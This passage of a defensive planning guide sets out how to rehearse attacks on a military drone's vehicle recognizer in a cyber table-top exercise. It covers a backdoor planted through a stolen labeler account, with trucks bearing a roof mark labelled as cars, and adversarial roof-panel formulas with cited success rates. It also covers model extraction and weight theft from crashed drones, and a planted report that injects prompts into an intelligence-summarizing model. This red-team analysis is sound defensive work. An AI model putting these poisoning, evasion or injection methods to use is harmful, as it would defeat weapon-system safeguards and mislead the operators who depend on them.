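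The guide leaves room for a remedy because it allows scenarios that last for months. It also discusses logistics and business systems, which work far from the fighting, and advises planners to consider how the operators of those systems would prepare well before a conflict. A control team could treat the training pipeline as such a system and give it its own timeline, covering at least one 90-day retraining cycle. The row for the attack would then need three dates: when the poison enters the data, when the poisoned weights reach the drone, and when someone shows the trigger. The contractor's and subcontractor's defenses apply before the second date, and after it the defense depends almost entirely on the drone's operators.

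The delay is a problem for the attacker as well. Someone who changes labels 120 days ahead has to guess whether the recognizer will still be in use and whether the contractor will keep those pictures. Banerjee and Aarne describe the poisoning of public data as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the data get through the filters or have the intended effect. An insider can study the filters and target the poisoning better. These uncertainties belong in the assumptions column, where they can later inform the likelihood score.

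### No visible fault and no quick restart

During the exercise, the operational team discusses how it would work around an attack and how long recovery would take. The system briefing provides restart and reload times for this discussion. Most of the usual answers do not work when the attack has poisoned a recognizer rather than frozen a display.

Restarting the drone reloads the same weights, and the signature check passes because the contractor did sign them. Sending up the other drone doesn't help, since it carries the same weights. Going back to an older set could work, but only if the program has kept one and knows that it predates the poison. A proper repair means finding the bad examples, removing them, retraining the model and approving it again. That could take weeks, or fail if nobody can find the examples. Banerjee and Aarne call the auditing of training data "significantly underdeveloped".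 They cite one experiment in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

The crew has one immediate workaround, ignoring the recognizer and watching the video, but it has to know that something is wrong. If the model labels a marked truck as a car, nothing alerts the crew. The opposite backdoor, which makes the model label a car as a truck, would at least give the crew a picture to check. The Department of War notes that an attacker may want a malfunction to look like an ordinary maintenance fault. An attack on a recognizer is even easier to hide, because everyone expects a recognizer to make some mistakes.

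The way the opposing force presents the attack can hide this problem. If it begins by announcing that the model is poisoned, the operators will naturally say they would switch it off. It would be better to show the crew a normal screen with no trucks on the list, ask what they would do next, and explain the cause only after they answer. The notetakers should record the crew's answers from before and after the explanation, because the earlier answer is closer to what would happen on a real mission. The program has little other evidence to use. The National Academies committee found that the impact of adversarial attacks on people working with AI systems "has not been well understood".

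### How much cyber defense can do

The exercise handles break-ins much better than delayed and invisible effects, so it matters how many poisoning attacks need a break-in. The National Academies committee said in 2023 that strong cyber defense is the first line of defense against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks on AI. A model is software, and its training data sit on computers, so an attacker usually has to get into those computers first. The committee added that older threats such as insiders and network flaws often matter more than the new ones. It also argued that testers can't try every trigger, so the Air Force has to rely on keeping adversaries away from the data.

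The committee therefore recommends "zero trust" for all the Air Force's AI-enabled systems. Under this approach, a network keeps verifying every user and device, including those already inside it. The committee thinks a good implementation would cover much, if not all, of the attack surface.

This is convincing for the stolen labeling account, because the attack fails if the attacker can't get into the account. The committee doubts that attacks requiring free access to a model would be practical against deployed Air Force systems, given the defenses those systems already have. But someone who poisons labels doesn't need access to a deployed system, so protection against this attack depends on how well the subcontractor secures its accounts.

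The committee itself acknowledges that an adversary can use camouflage and deception to poison training images and labels without any cyber breach. The camp could disguise its trucks so well that honest labelers label them as cars. Zero trust would not stop this, because the camera, the data link and the labeler are all genuine. The committee also concedes that zero trust may not apply to data from outside the system's boundary, and that retraining on operational data lets in the adversary's input.

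Of the recognizer's 100,000 training images, 90,000 are frames from the unit's flights or public photographs. Outsiders could in principle influence what those images show without breaking into anything. They would have little control over which images the contractor keeps or how the labelers mark them, so this attack is probably less reliable than using the stolen account. But a control team that relied on cyber defense alone would leave most of the training data out of the discussion.

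Banerjee and Aarne divide a typical attack into two phases. The attacker first compromises the developer's infrastructure and then exploits the training process. An attacker who poisons only public data can skip the first phase. They recommend that separate teams rehearse the two phases, because people who are good at breaking into networks usually know little about attacking models, and vice versa. The machine-learning team would start with an assumed level of access.

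A table top can easily use this idea because it already records access and effects on separate tabs. The opposing force would hold one discussion about how someone might take over a labeler's account and another that assumes someone has. Otherwise, participants could become convinced that the subcontractor's logins are secure and stop before asking what bad labels would do to the mission.

The two authors say they are unsure how to rehearse poisoning of pre-training, the first and largest round of a model's training. Later training may remove the poison. If it doesn't, and the poison proves hard to remove by other means, the developer may have to restart training at ruinous cost. A table top avoids that danger because nobody trains a model, but for the same reason it can't show whether the poison would survive. For the recognizer's pretrained model, the analysts should record the poison's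 survival as an open question for testing.

The report also applies only partly here because it deals with the most advanced general-purpose models. The concern about cost is much weaker for a small recognizer that the contractor retrains four times a year anyway. The threat it describes is still relevant. One of its examples is a drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target.

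### The poisoning row for the example recognizer

The row below describes the attack through the labeler's account. The account takeover has its own entry on the access tab. The Department of War wants each attack to have a single effect, so general degradation and false nominations would need separate rows. It also wants the operational impact column to describe what the operators see and do, separately from what happens inside the system. The identifier follows the guide's sample list, in which the opposing force's fourth mission is to deceive.

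| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M4A1V1 |
| Goal | Keep trucks that carry the terrorist leader or his guards off the strike crew's nomination list. |
| Attack method | Data poisoning through a labeler's account at the subcontractor (see the access tab). |
| Attack description | The attacker labels trucks with a certain roof mark as cars. The contractor retrains the recognizer on these labels and signs the new weights without knowing about the backdoor. |
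| Assumptions | The attacker controls the account before the training set closes. Frames from earlier flights show trucks with the mark. The one-in-twenty check does not reveal a pattern. The contractor's approval test includes no marked trucks. The bad labels are numerous enough to create a backdoor, which nobody has tested. |
| When in the mission timeline | The poison enters about 120 days before the mission, outside the timeline. The weights reach the drones about 60 days before. The effect begins when a marked truck comes into view. |
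| Possible system impact | The recognizer labels marked trucks as cars on every drone that carries these weights. It handles other vehicles normally, the signature check passes and no fault message appears. |
| Operational impact | The nomination list looks normal, but the marked truck is not on it. The crew has no reason to check the video for it or to switch the recognizer off. An operator who happens to notice the truck would probably correct the label as an ordinary mistake and carry on. |

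## Evasion in a table top

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input, often while the drone is overhead, and leaves the training data and weights intact. The camp can therefore get a truck past the recognizer without tampering with training data months in advance.

### How a small change crosses a boundary

The recognizer gives each vehicle a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. It helps to think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Somewhere between the trucks and the cars runs a boundary where the two scores are equal. The attacker starts with a point on the truck side and looks for a small move that ends on the car side. The standard formulation is

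$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $y$ is its correct label, "truck". The attacker adds the change $\delta$, which has one number for each pixel value. Its size, $\|\delta\|$, must not exceed the limit $\varepsilon$. As in training, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ measures how wrong its output is. The attacker changes the image to raise $L$, which training lowers by changing the weights. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "car", the attacker instead looks for the $\delta$ that minimizes $L$ for that label.

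An invented example shows why a small change can be enough. A color image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 percent of its range shifts the truck's lead over the car by only 0.0001. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each value to reduce that lead. Changing all 30,000 values this way shrinks the lead by 3, which may be enough to put the car ahead. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the lead by only about 0.02, because its effects mostly cancel out. A recognizer that copes well with grainy video can therefore still fail against a deliberate pattern. Real models respond in more complicated ways, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate after each one.

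### Changing pixels and changing trucks

The formula assumes that the attacker can edit pixels. To do that in flight, the attacker would have to break into the drone's onboard computer or its connection to the camera. A table top can handle this digital version easily because it is an ordinary break-in with an unusual effect. It is also an odd choice, because anyone who can rewrite video inside the drone can probably delete the truck from the nomination list.

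Physical evasion leaves the electronics alone. The attacker paints the truck, fixes a printed panel called a patch to its roof, or sets out decoys, such as a car dressed up as a truck. Only part of the image changes, but that part can change a great deal. The pattern also has to work from viewpoints that the attacker does not control, so researchers design it to work on average:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,p,t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

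In this version, $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is a random combination of conditions such as angle, distance and light, and $A(x,p,t)$ is the image with the pattern in place under those conditions. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over many such combinations.

Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker without the weights has to solve them using a substitute model's weights. A copy of the recognizer would be the best substitute, but researchers have also succeeded with models that were far from copies. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the first vehicle camouflage of this kind, by Zhang and colleagues. They trained a neural network to imitate both a simulator that applied the camouflage and the detector's response to the result. Then they searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score.

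How well a pattern transfers from the substitute to the real model is hard to predict. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026) designed clothing patterns to hide people from detectors on drones and tested them digitally on eight detectors. A pattern designed against Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93 percent of cases. It also succeeded in 96 percent of cases against two other detectors, but in only 40 percent against YOLOv3. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 worked on that model in 67 percent of cases, but in only 14 percent on YOLOv9, from the same family. An opposing force therefore can't assume that an attacker's success rate falls by a fixed amount without the real model's weights, and even a substitute that seems similar to the real model may be a poor one.

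### From road signs to car roofs

In an early experiment that the National Academies committee cites, researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier took it for a speed-limit sign. *BadNets* had produced the same mistake by tampering with the classifier's training, but these researchers changed only the sign. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a road test in which researchers drove toward a pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the person held a blank sheet of paper, and failed completely when the sheet carried the attack patch. The blank sheet rules out the paper itself as the cause. The researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly control the conditions.

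*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) studies the closest match to the example recognizer. The detector, a version of YOLOv3, also started from everyday photographs and then learned to find vehicles from above. Woo and Lee assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and designed patches to lower its confidence that any vehicle was present. The design process penalized abrupt color changes and colors that a printer can't reproduce. They tried a panel of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the car's roof and long strips on the ground around the car.

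The table gives the detector's average precision in the digital tests. This measure combines how many vehicles the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Average precision was 56 percent without any patch.

| Placement | Random pattern | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Panel on the roof | 20% | 6% |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 27% | 7% |
| Strips on two sides | 40% | 11% |

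Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimized patterns, but the random patterns also caused much of it. On the roof, the random panel caused a drop of 36 percentage points, and the optimized panel in the table caused a drop of 50. For a table top, this means that an attacker with no knowledge of the model may still have a useful attack, and that some of the effect is ordinary camouflage.

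The effects were smaller in the physical tests, for which Woo and Lee cite an earlier paper. From about 40 meters up, the roof panel reduced the detector's score to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal value. The strips, which had reduced the score most in the digital tests, reduced it only to between 43 and 75 percent. From a drone at about 60 meters, the roof panel reduced the score to 21 percent of normal in shade, but the score stayed at half of normal or higher in direct sun.

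Even a modest drop in score could keep a truck off the crew's list, because the example recognizer nominates trucks only at 0.80 or above. If the score fell in the same proportion as in the weakest of these results, a truck that normally scores 0.93 would score about 0.70 and not be nominated. But these results are averages over many frames, and one good view might still put the truck on the list.

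### Distance, angle, weather and sensor

In the guide's scenario, the camp lies at 10,000 feet and the drone flies at 20,000. Even if both figures are heights above sea level, the drone is about 3 kilometers above the camp, some 50 times farther than in the highest of these tests. A long lens can make up for much of the distance, so the number of pixels a truck fills is more useful to the engineers than the distance itself. If one pixel covers 10 centimeters of ground, the roof panel fills about 12 by 8 pixels, and any detail in the pattern smaller than 10 centimeters disappears.

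Attackers can prepare for changes in distance. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the clothing pattern hid the person in 93 percent of cases when they designed it for several apparent sizes, and in 59 percent when they did not. But they designed it only for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, and a drone circling over the camp may look down much more steeply.

Weather weakens both the recognizer and the attack. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, snow, fog and other effects to their images, average precision fell from 56 to 34 percent without any patch. The roof pattern cut the detector's confidence by 64 percent in these conditions, compared with 73 percent without the added effects. They conclude that designing a patch to account for weather does not help the attacker. Their confidence results support this, but the patches designed for weather reduced average precision slightly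 more, so the question is still open. The guide's scenario assumes clear skies, so nobody will discuss weather unless the control team changes that assumption.

The type of sensor may matter most. Woo and Lee cite work showing that differences between cameras strongly affect how reliably a patch works. An infrared camera records heat, so a pattern that depends on printed colors may barely show up on it. If the drone switches to infrared at night, the camp may need a different disguise for that part of the 24-hour watch.

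Much of the other "real-world" evidence comes from tests on scale-model cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 4,032 photographs of seven 1:12 models, taken in sunlight, shadow and darkness at stated distances of 5 and 10 centimeters. At full size, the longer distance would be 1.2 meters. Such tests can compare patterns, but they give the opposing force no basis for claiming that a pattern works against a detector on a military drone.

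Disguises that someone could realistically apply also tend to be weaker. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unrestricted patterns were highly effective against overhead detection, while practical ones were less so. Changing the vehicle's shape as well, which a truck crew could do with boards or a frame, recovered most of the lost effectiveness.

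### An attack with an empty kill chain

In the exercise, the opposing force would start with reconnaissance, as usual. It might find out which pretrained model the contractor used, build a substitute and print a roof panel. It could rehearse with a small commercial drone and a borrowed truck. After that, the usual stages of a cyber attack no longer apply. The truck drives into the camp with the panel on its roof, and the recognizer labels the truck as a car or gives it too low a score. The closest equivalent to a command channel is a lookout who tells the driver when to uncover the panel.

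Analysts used to complete chains may think the blanks under access, pivot, and command and control are missing information, or may drop the row because it gives testers no port or login to try. Writing "none needed" in the blanks avoids both mistakes. The optional column that adjusts an effect's likelihood for the difficulty of access should leave the likelihood unchanged. Testers can still get test points from the row, but these will be patterns, camera angles and lighting conditions.

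Operators have better workarounds for evasion than for poisoning. The unit can look from another angle, switch to another sensor or temporarily show the crew low-scoring vehicles. In the longer term, the contractor can train the recognizer on images of disguised trucks. The National Academies committee recommends this approach, called adversarial training, for weaknesses that attack teams have found. All of these depend on somebody suspecting that the list is incomplete, so the presenter should again show the crew a normal screen before explaining the attack.

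### Whether a painted truck is a cyberattack

By the glossary in the guide, it is not. The false label appears inside the onboard computer, but the attacker acts outside cyberspace.

Other parts of the guide suggest that evasion belongs in a table top. The camera counts as part of the attack surface because an attacker can affect the system through it. The guide's sample recommendations also include measures against GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false navigation signals to a working receiver and does not need to log in to anything. It is hard to see why a table top should discuss false signals to the drone's GPS receiver but not a false picture to its camera. The National Academies committee describes altering the environment to cause a misclassification as an attack that bypasses the traditional attack surface, and it wants testers to consider such attacks.

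The guide's drone example makes the omission more likely because it rules out physical attacks on the drone or its ground station and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Neither exclusion strictly covers a painted truck, but a busy control team could easily assume that one does. The exclusions apply only to the example. The Department of War tells the opposing force to settle whether it may combine cyberattacks with missiles or electronic warfare, and lists electronic warfare testers among the people to consider for the team.

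It doesn't list anyone who specializes in camouflage. A penetration tester on the opposing force is unlikely to think of paint. The operational team may include people with weapons and tactics experience who know how to hide trucks under nets, but they may not know that software can overlook a truck in plain sight. Unless the facilitator asks about camouflage directly, each group may leave the subject to the other.

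If the cyber team leaves the painted truck to others, the program needs to check that another team is responsible for testing it. Electronic warfare testers might look only at jamming and false signals. Camouflage testers might check whether a person can see the truck, and dismiss a disguise as harmless because anyone could still see it. The dangerous pattern is one that hides the truck from the model but not from people, and a program could complete cyber, electronic warfare and camouflage testing without trying it.

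The program would also miss combinations of attacks if its exercise excluded both jamming and paint. The camp could jam the data link just enough to spoil the live video but let still images through. The crew would then rely more on the nomination list, so a truck that never appears on it would be more valuable to the enemy.

### The case for leaving it out

There are good reasons to handle evasion outside the table top. If paint counts as a cyberattack, mud, nets and smoke may count too, and the exercise has only a few days for attacks that can each take 20 minutes. Although the National Academies committee is concerned about the environment, it considers risks that come through cyber access the most likely. A cyber team can also contribute little to judging whether an evasion attack is feasible. The roof panel's effect varied greatly between sun and shade, and a team could not have predicted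 those numbers through discussion.

Other tests may suit the question better. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, as the committee quotes it, the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes three assessments for systems with machine learning: one for attacks on the model, one for ordinary cyberattacks and one for the model's performance.

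This is a strong argument against judging the feasibility of evasion in a table top, but a weaker one against discussing its effect on the mission. Smith's workflow combines the findings of all three assessments in one impact analysis with the people who own the system. Those people already attend the table top, and asking the crew how it would notice a missing truck takes minutes. A sensible compromise is to keep one evasion row, discuss its impact and leave its feasibility to a test. A control team that still excludes evasion should write down which test team will cover it, and get that team to agree.

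### Prompt injection

Some weapon systems may also contain a language model, for instance one that summarizes intelligence reports for the planners. The corresponding attack on this component is prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves the weights unchanged but adds text to the input that the model treats as an instruction. A planted report might tell the model to omit any mention of trucks near the camp. If the planners collect reports from public websites, the attacker can plant one without breaking into anything. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through its documents instead of typing to it. NIST sees additional risks in agents, which are language models that can use tools, since injected text can then lead to actions such as running code or sending data out. An attack on an agent fits the kill chain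 much better than a painted truck does, because the document provides the access, the agent's connections to other systems provide the pivot, and further documents can serve as a command channel. The opposing force should ask what text the model reads, who can write that text, and what the model can do without a person's approval.

### The evasion row for the example recognizer

In the row below, the attacker lacks the weights but knows which pretrained model the contractor used. An attacker with the weights would be a second variant, M4A2V2. Decoys that put false trucks on the list have a different effect, so they need their own row.

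| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M4A2V1 |
| Goal | Keep a truck that carries the terrorist leader or his guards off the strike crew's nomination list. |
| Attack method | Physical evasion with a printed roof panel. Access, pivot and command and control: none needed. |
| Attack description | The attacker builds a substitute from the same pretrained model, designs a pattern that misleads it and fixes the printed panel to the truck's roof. |
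| Assumptions | The pattern transfers from the substitute to the recognizer. The panel fills enough pixels at the drone's actual distance and camera angle. The drone uses its daylight camera, and the sky is clear. Nobody has tested the pattern against the recognizer. |
| When in the mission timeline | The attacker prepares the panel before the mission. The effect begins when the truck comes into view and lasts while the panel is visible. |
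| Possible system impact | The recognizer labels the truck as a car or gives it a score below 0.80. The weights are unchanged, other vehicles are unaffected and no fault message appears. |
| Operational impact | The nomination list looks normal, but the truck is not on it. An operator watching the live video may see a truck with an odd roof and assume that the recognizer has seen it too. |

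## Model extraction in a table top

The attacker who designed the roof panel had to work from a substitute model and hope the pattern would also fool the recognizer. Model extraction is a way to get a copy of the recognizer, which an attacker can use to test patterns before anyone drives a truck into the camp.

### Learning a copy and taking the file

An attacker can train a copy of the model on its answers to many queries, or steal the weights file from a contractor's server, a maintenance laptop or a crashed drone. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats direct theft as a separate threat because an attacker who sends queries doesn't need access to the weights. The defenses also differ, because limiting queries doesn't protect weights stored on a laptop.

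A stolen file is an exact copy, while a learned copy is usually approximate. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes three goals for a learned copy. It may match the original on every possible input, match it on the kind of input that the original was built for, or simply do the same job well. For matching, researchers measure fidelity, the share of $m$ test images on which the copy $\hat f$ and the original $f_\theta$ agree:

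$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f_\theta(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of images may agree on only 80 percent if they fail on different ones. That hardly matters to someone who just wants a vehicle recognizer, but an attacker planning evasion needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes high-fidelity copies as especially valuable for later attacks.

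### From simple models to part of a language model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how cheap queries could be. They attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's online services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Some were logistic regressions, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a confidence score. With two classes, the score $s$ gives the attacker a simple equation:

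$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{s}{1-s} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and sees $s$, so the only unknowns are the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$. If the input has $d$ values, there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries are very likely enough to solve for them.

On Amazon, the team took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model trained on digits. Their longest attack, on a BigML decision tree, used a different method and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. At BigML's minimum charge for querying other customers' models, 4,013 queries would have cost about $0.40 to $20, depending on the user's subscription, though model owners could charge more.

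The obvious defense is to return only labels and hide the scores. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model from labels alone, with more than 99 percent agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores. The contractor's test service shows a score for every vehicle, so hiding the scores could make its model harder to copy but might not prevent copying.

These models were tiny by current standards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked much larger ones but recovered only the last layer. That layer turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g_\theta(x)$, into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary:

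$$z = W\, g_\theta(x)$$

The list of scores $z$ may have 32,000 entries, while $h$ is only a few thousand. Once the attacker has collected $h$ sufficiently varied answers, every further answer is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find $h$ from the point at which this happens, and the same calculation gives the matrix $W$, up to a transformation the attacker can't determine. On an open model with $h = 2{,}048$, slightly more than 2,048 complete answers were enough to find $h$.

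Commercial services didn't show complete score lists, so the researchers reconstructed them from partial ones. They extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only $h$, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder.

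The method would not work on the example recognizer. It requires more output scores than internal numbers, and the recognizer has only three classes. An attacker with access to the test service would more likely train a model to imitate the recognizer.

### How many queries an imitation needs

Recent experiments give no standard number of queries for copying a model. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on models that classify items in a network, such as linked documents. For one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly until the attacks had used about half of the benchmark's full query budget, then leveled off. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared four attacks on language models, with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries, and found that extra queries can make a copy worse. At 10,000 queries, two attacks produced copies that could still do the tasks but were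 much less faithful to the original.

Defenses are just as hard to judge from another model's results. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tested a type of model that adds randomness when it encodes its input. On images of handwritten digits, copies of this model agreed with it less often than copies of an ordinary model agreed with their original. There was little difference on pictures of clothing.

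*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, declines to rank extraction methods across papers because the experiments differ in too many ways. It also warns that one request may involve many evaluations of the model, so researchers should say what they are counting.

The same problem arises with the recognizer's test service. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 labeled vehicles (an invented number) and the service accepts 200 images a day from each account. With one vehicle per image, that would take 250 days, almost three retraining cycles. But the service returns a label and score for each vehicle, so an attacker who sends pictures of parking lots with 20 vehicles each could finish in under two weeks. A contractor who says the service has a daily limit should also say how many labels and scores it can return per image.

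### Why the drone is a better target than its answers

Unlike a commercial service, a weapon doesn't have to answer strangers, and in flight the recognizer's answers go only to the strike crew. The camp could park a truck in the open and see whether anyone attacks it, but the crew uses its own judgment before acting on the label. At best the camp would learn one uncertain yes or no, and it would lose the truck if the answer was yes. Even the simplest of the attacks on Amazon took hundreds of queries that returned scores. The National Academies committee's doubts about attacks that need free access to a deployed model are convincing here.

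They are less convincing for the weights. A commercial service can keep its model in a guarded data center, but the drone unit flies its model over the enemy. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the finished model file and the repository that stores it as separate assets. The planners should go further and list every place that holds a copy of the recognizer's weights, because each has different protections.

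| Route to the recognizer | What the attacker gets | Main cost or obstacle | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the allied unit's account | An imitation of uncertain fidelity | Taking over the account, then collecting enough answers | Unusual numbers or types of images in the service's logs |
| Break-in at the contractor | Exact weights, perhaps with training images and code | Getting past the contractor's defenses | The contractor's security monitoring |
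| Theft or infection of the maintenance laptop | Exact weights, if the laptop keeps a copy | Reaching the unit's equipment | A missing laptop or a malware scan |
| Recovery of a crashed drone | Exact weights, if the storage survives | Reaching the wreck first and working out the file format | The unit knows it lost a drone, but not whether anyone read the file |

An opposing force that knows extraction only from research on online services may spend all its time querying the model. It should start by asking who could obtain the model file.

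### A theft that leaves today's mission alone

The Department of War suggests eight sample objectives for the opposing force, the last of which is to exfiltrate data without detection. The opposing force could propose that the camp recovers the weights from a crashed drone. In the guide's example, the attackers may not shoot down or jam the drone, but they may assume prior access to the platform. The control team could also stipulate that an engine failed near the camp. The attackers would then gain access by reaching the wreck and removing its storage, without needing a pivot or command channel.

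The case for calling this attack a cyberattack is stronger than it is for the painted truck, because the attacker copies a file from an embedded processor, and the Department of War includes embedded processors in its description of cyberspace.

The crew will probably talk about the lost aircraft. The unit has only two working drones, so losing one would leave a gap in the 24-hour watch. That gap is serious, but it would be the same if the drone had no recognizer, so it belongs in its own row. The presenter should then ask what changes because the enemy has the weights. The correct answer is that nothing changes for the rest of this mission, because the other drone's recognizer works as before.

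The harm comes later, as it often does with exfiltration. The Department of War notes that stolen data can enable further attacks. With the weights, the camp can calculate a roof pattern against the real model and test as many versions as it likes on its own computers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an attacker who studies a stolen model offline avoids the original system's access controls and usage limits. The camp may also learn something about the training images, including the 60,000 frames from the unit's own flights. Tramèr and colleagues note that many attacks that recover such information work better with direct access to the model.

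Retraining limits the damage somewhat. If the crash is equally likely on any day of the 90-day cycle, there is a two-in-three chance that the unit is still using the stolen weights 30 days later. After the next update, the stolen model is only a substitute for the deployed one. It is probably a good substitute, since the two versions share a pretrained model and most of their training images. But one of the clothing patterns transferred poorly between two detectors of the same family, so this needs to be tested.

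### One attack at a time

The Department of War tells the opposing force not to present attacks "as multiple effects occurring at once". The operational team lead also assesses each row of the analysis table independently. The control team combines attacks only in vignettes for the final report. A vignette describes an attack from its assumptions to its effect on the mission, and may include several attacks in sequence or in parallel.

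Giving each step its own row lets analysts reuse a row in several stories and look for a defense against each step. If the opposing force presented the theft and the roof panel as a single attack, the participants might discuss only camera angles and never ask why the weights file is unencrypted.

The problem is that the analysts agree on likelihood and impact scores in the second working meeting, before the opposing force lead selects attacks for the vignettes. When the lead makes that selection, the extraction row already has an impact score based on a mission that extraction did not harm.

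The sample impact rubric has columns for delay, system performance and data loss. The theft causes no delay and leaves the original recognizer's performance unchanged, so it gets the lowest rating in both columns. The data loss rating depends on classification level, with classified data rated highest and public data second lowest. The same theft could rate very high or very low, depending on how the program has marked the weights. If the attacker trained a copy by querying the test service, analysts might choose "no data compromised", because no file left the contractor's computers. None of these ratings reflects what the camp can do with the model.

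A low rating for extraction can also distort the rating for evasion. Analysts may rate evasion with the real weights as severe but unlikely, because the attacker has to steal the weights first, and rate the theft as feasible but harmless. Each row then looks tolerable by itself, so encrypting the weights file gets a low priority even though it could interrupt the attack sequence.

### A linked row or a second mission

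The simplest fix is to add a column for linked rows to the analysis table. The extraction row would list the evasion row that it enables, and the evasion row would list the theft among its assumptions. Analysts can already use the table's optional likelihood column to lower the likelihood of evasion if the weights are hard to steal, but no column lets them raise the importance of the theft because it enables evasion. Bitton and colleagues take a more formal approach by extending MulVAL, a tool that maps possible attack paths through a network, to include attacks on machine learning. A program with the right specialists could use such a tool, but a cross-reference is enough for a single pair of rows.

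The link should not automatically give the theft the same severity as the evasion. What matters is how much the real weights improve the attacker's chances:

$$\Delta = P(\text{evasion} \mid \text{real weights}) - P(\text{evasion} \mid \text{substitute})$$

Suppose a panel designed on a substitute model works 40 percent of the time and one designed on the real weights works 90 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). Stealing the weights then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. If the substitute's panel already works 85 percent of the time, the theft adds only 5 points, and encrypting the weights would do little to prevent evasion. The participants can't determine these rates by discussion, but they can record the comparison as an open question for testing.

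A more thorough fix is to add a second mission to the scenario, 30 days after the first. The unit returns to the camp with the same weights, which the people there have had a month to study. The opposing force presents the theft during the first mission and the roof panel during the second, so it still presents one attack at a time. A scenario may last for months, and the Department of War also lets analysts record different mission impacts under different operational assumptions.

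A second mission makes the crew say what it would do after losing a drone. The crew might keep using the recognizer because nobody told it about the weights, or it might ask the contractor for new ones. However, the operational team needs time to prepare another timeline, and the participants need time to discuss it. For most programs, the linked row should be the minimum. A second mission is worth the time if the unit expects to lose aircraft over enemy territory or shares the model with allies.

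### Questions for anti-tamper specialists

Anti-tamper specialists try to prevent an enemy who has the hardware from learning how it works or copying what it contains, or at least to delay this. The Department of War already lists them as possible members of the operational team. It also refers programs with anti-tamper equipment to the restricted appendix of its testing guidebook.

They can help the exercise most if the control team tells them beforehand that the weights are worth protecting. Otherwise they may concentrate on the radio or the processor and treat the model as just another data file. During the discussion of the crashed drone, the opposing force could ask:

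- whether the drone stores the weights in encrypted form, and where it keeps the key
- whether someone could read the weights from memory while the recognizer is running
- whether the drone erases the weights after a crash, and whether that works without power
- how long the protection would delay a well-equipped laboratory

The last answer is useful even if the protection eventually fails. After a delay of 90 days, the stolen version of the recognizer would no longer be in use, though its weights could still help an attacker against its successor. The specialists should also know about the other copies. Encrypting the file on the drone achieves little if the maintenance laptop has an unencrypted copy, and no protection on the drone can stop someone from querying the test service.

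### The extraction row for the example recognizer

The row below covers the crashed drone. The test service and the break-in at the contractor would be variants M8A1V2 and M8A1V3. The last column, which is not in the guide's table, links the theft to M4A2V2, the variant of the roof-panel attack in which the attacker has the real weights.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M8A1V1 |
| Goal | Obtain the recognizer's weights so that the camp can design disguises against the real model. |
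| Attack method | Model extraction from captured hardware. Access: recovery of a crashed drone. Pivot and command and control: none needed. |
| Attack description | The attacker reaches the wreck before the unit does, removes the storage and copies the unencrypted weights file. |
| Assumptions | A drone comes down within the camp's reach. The storage survives. The drone does not erase the file. The attacker can work out the file format and run the model. |
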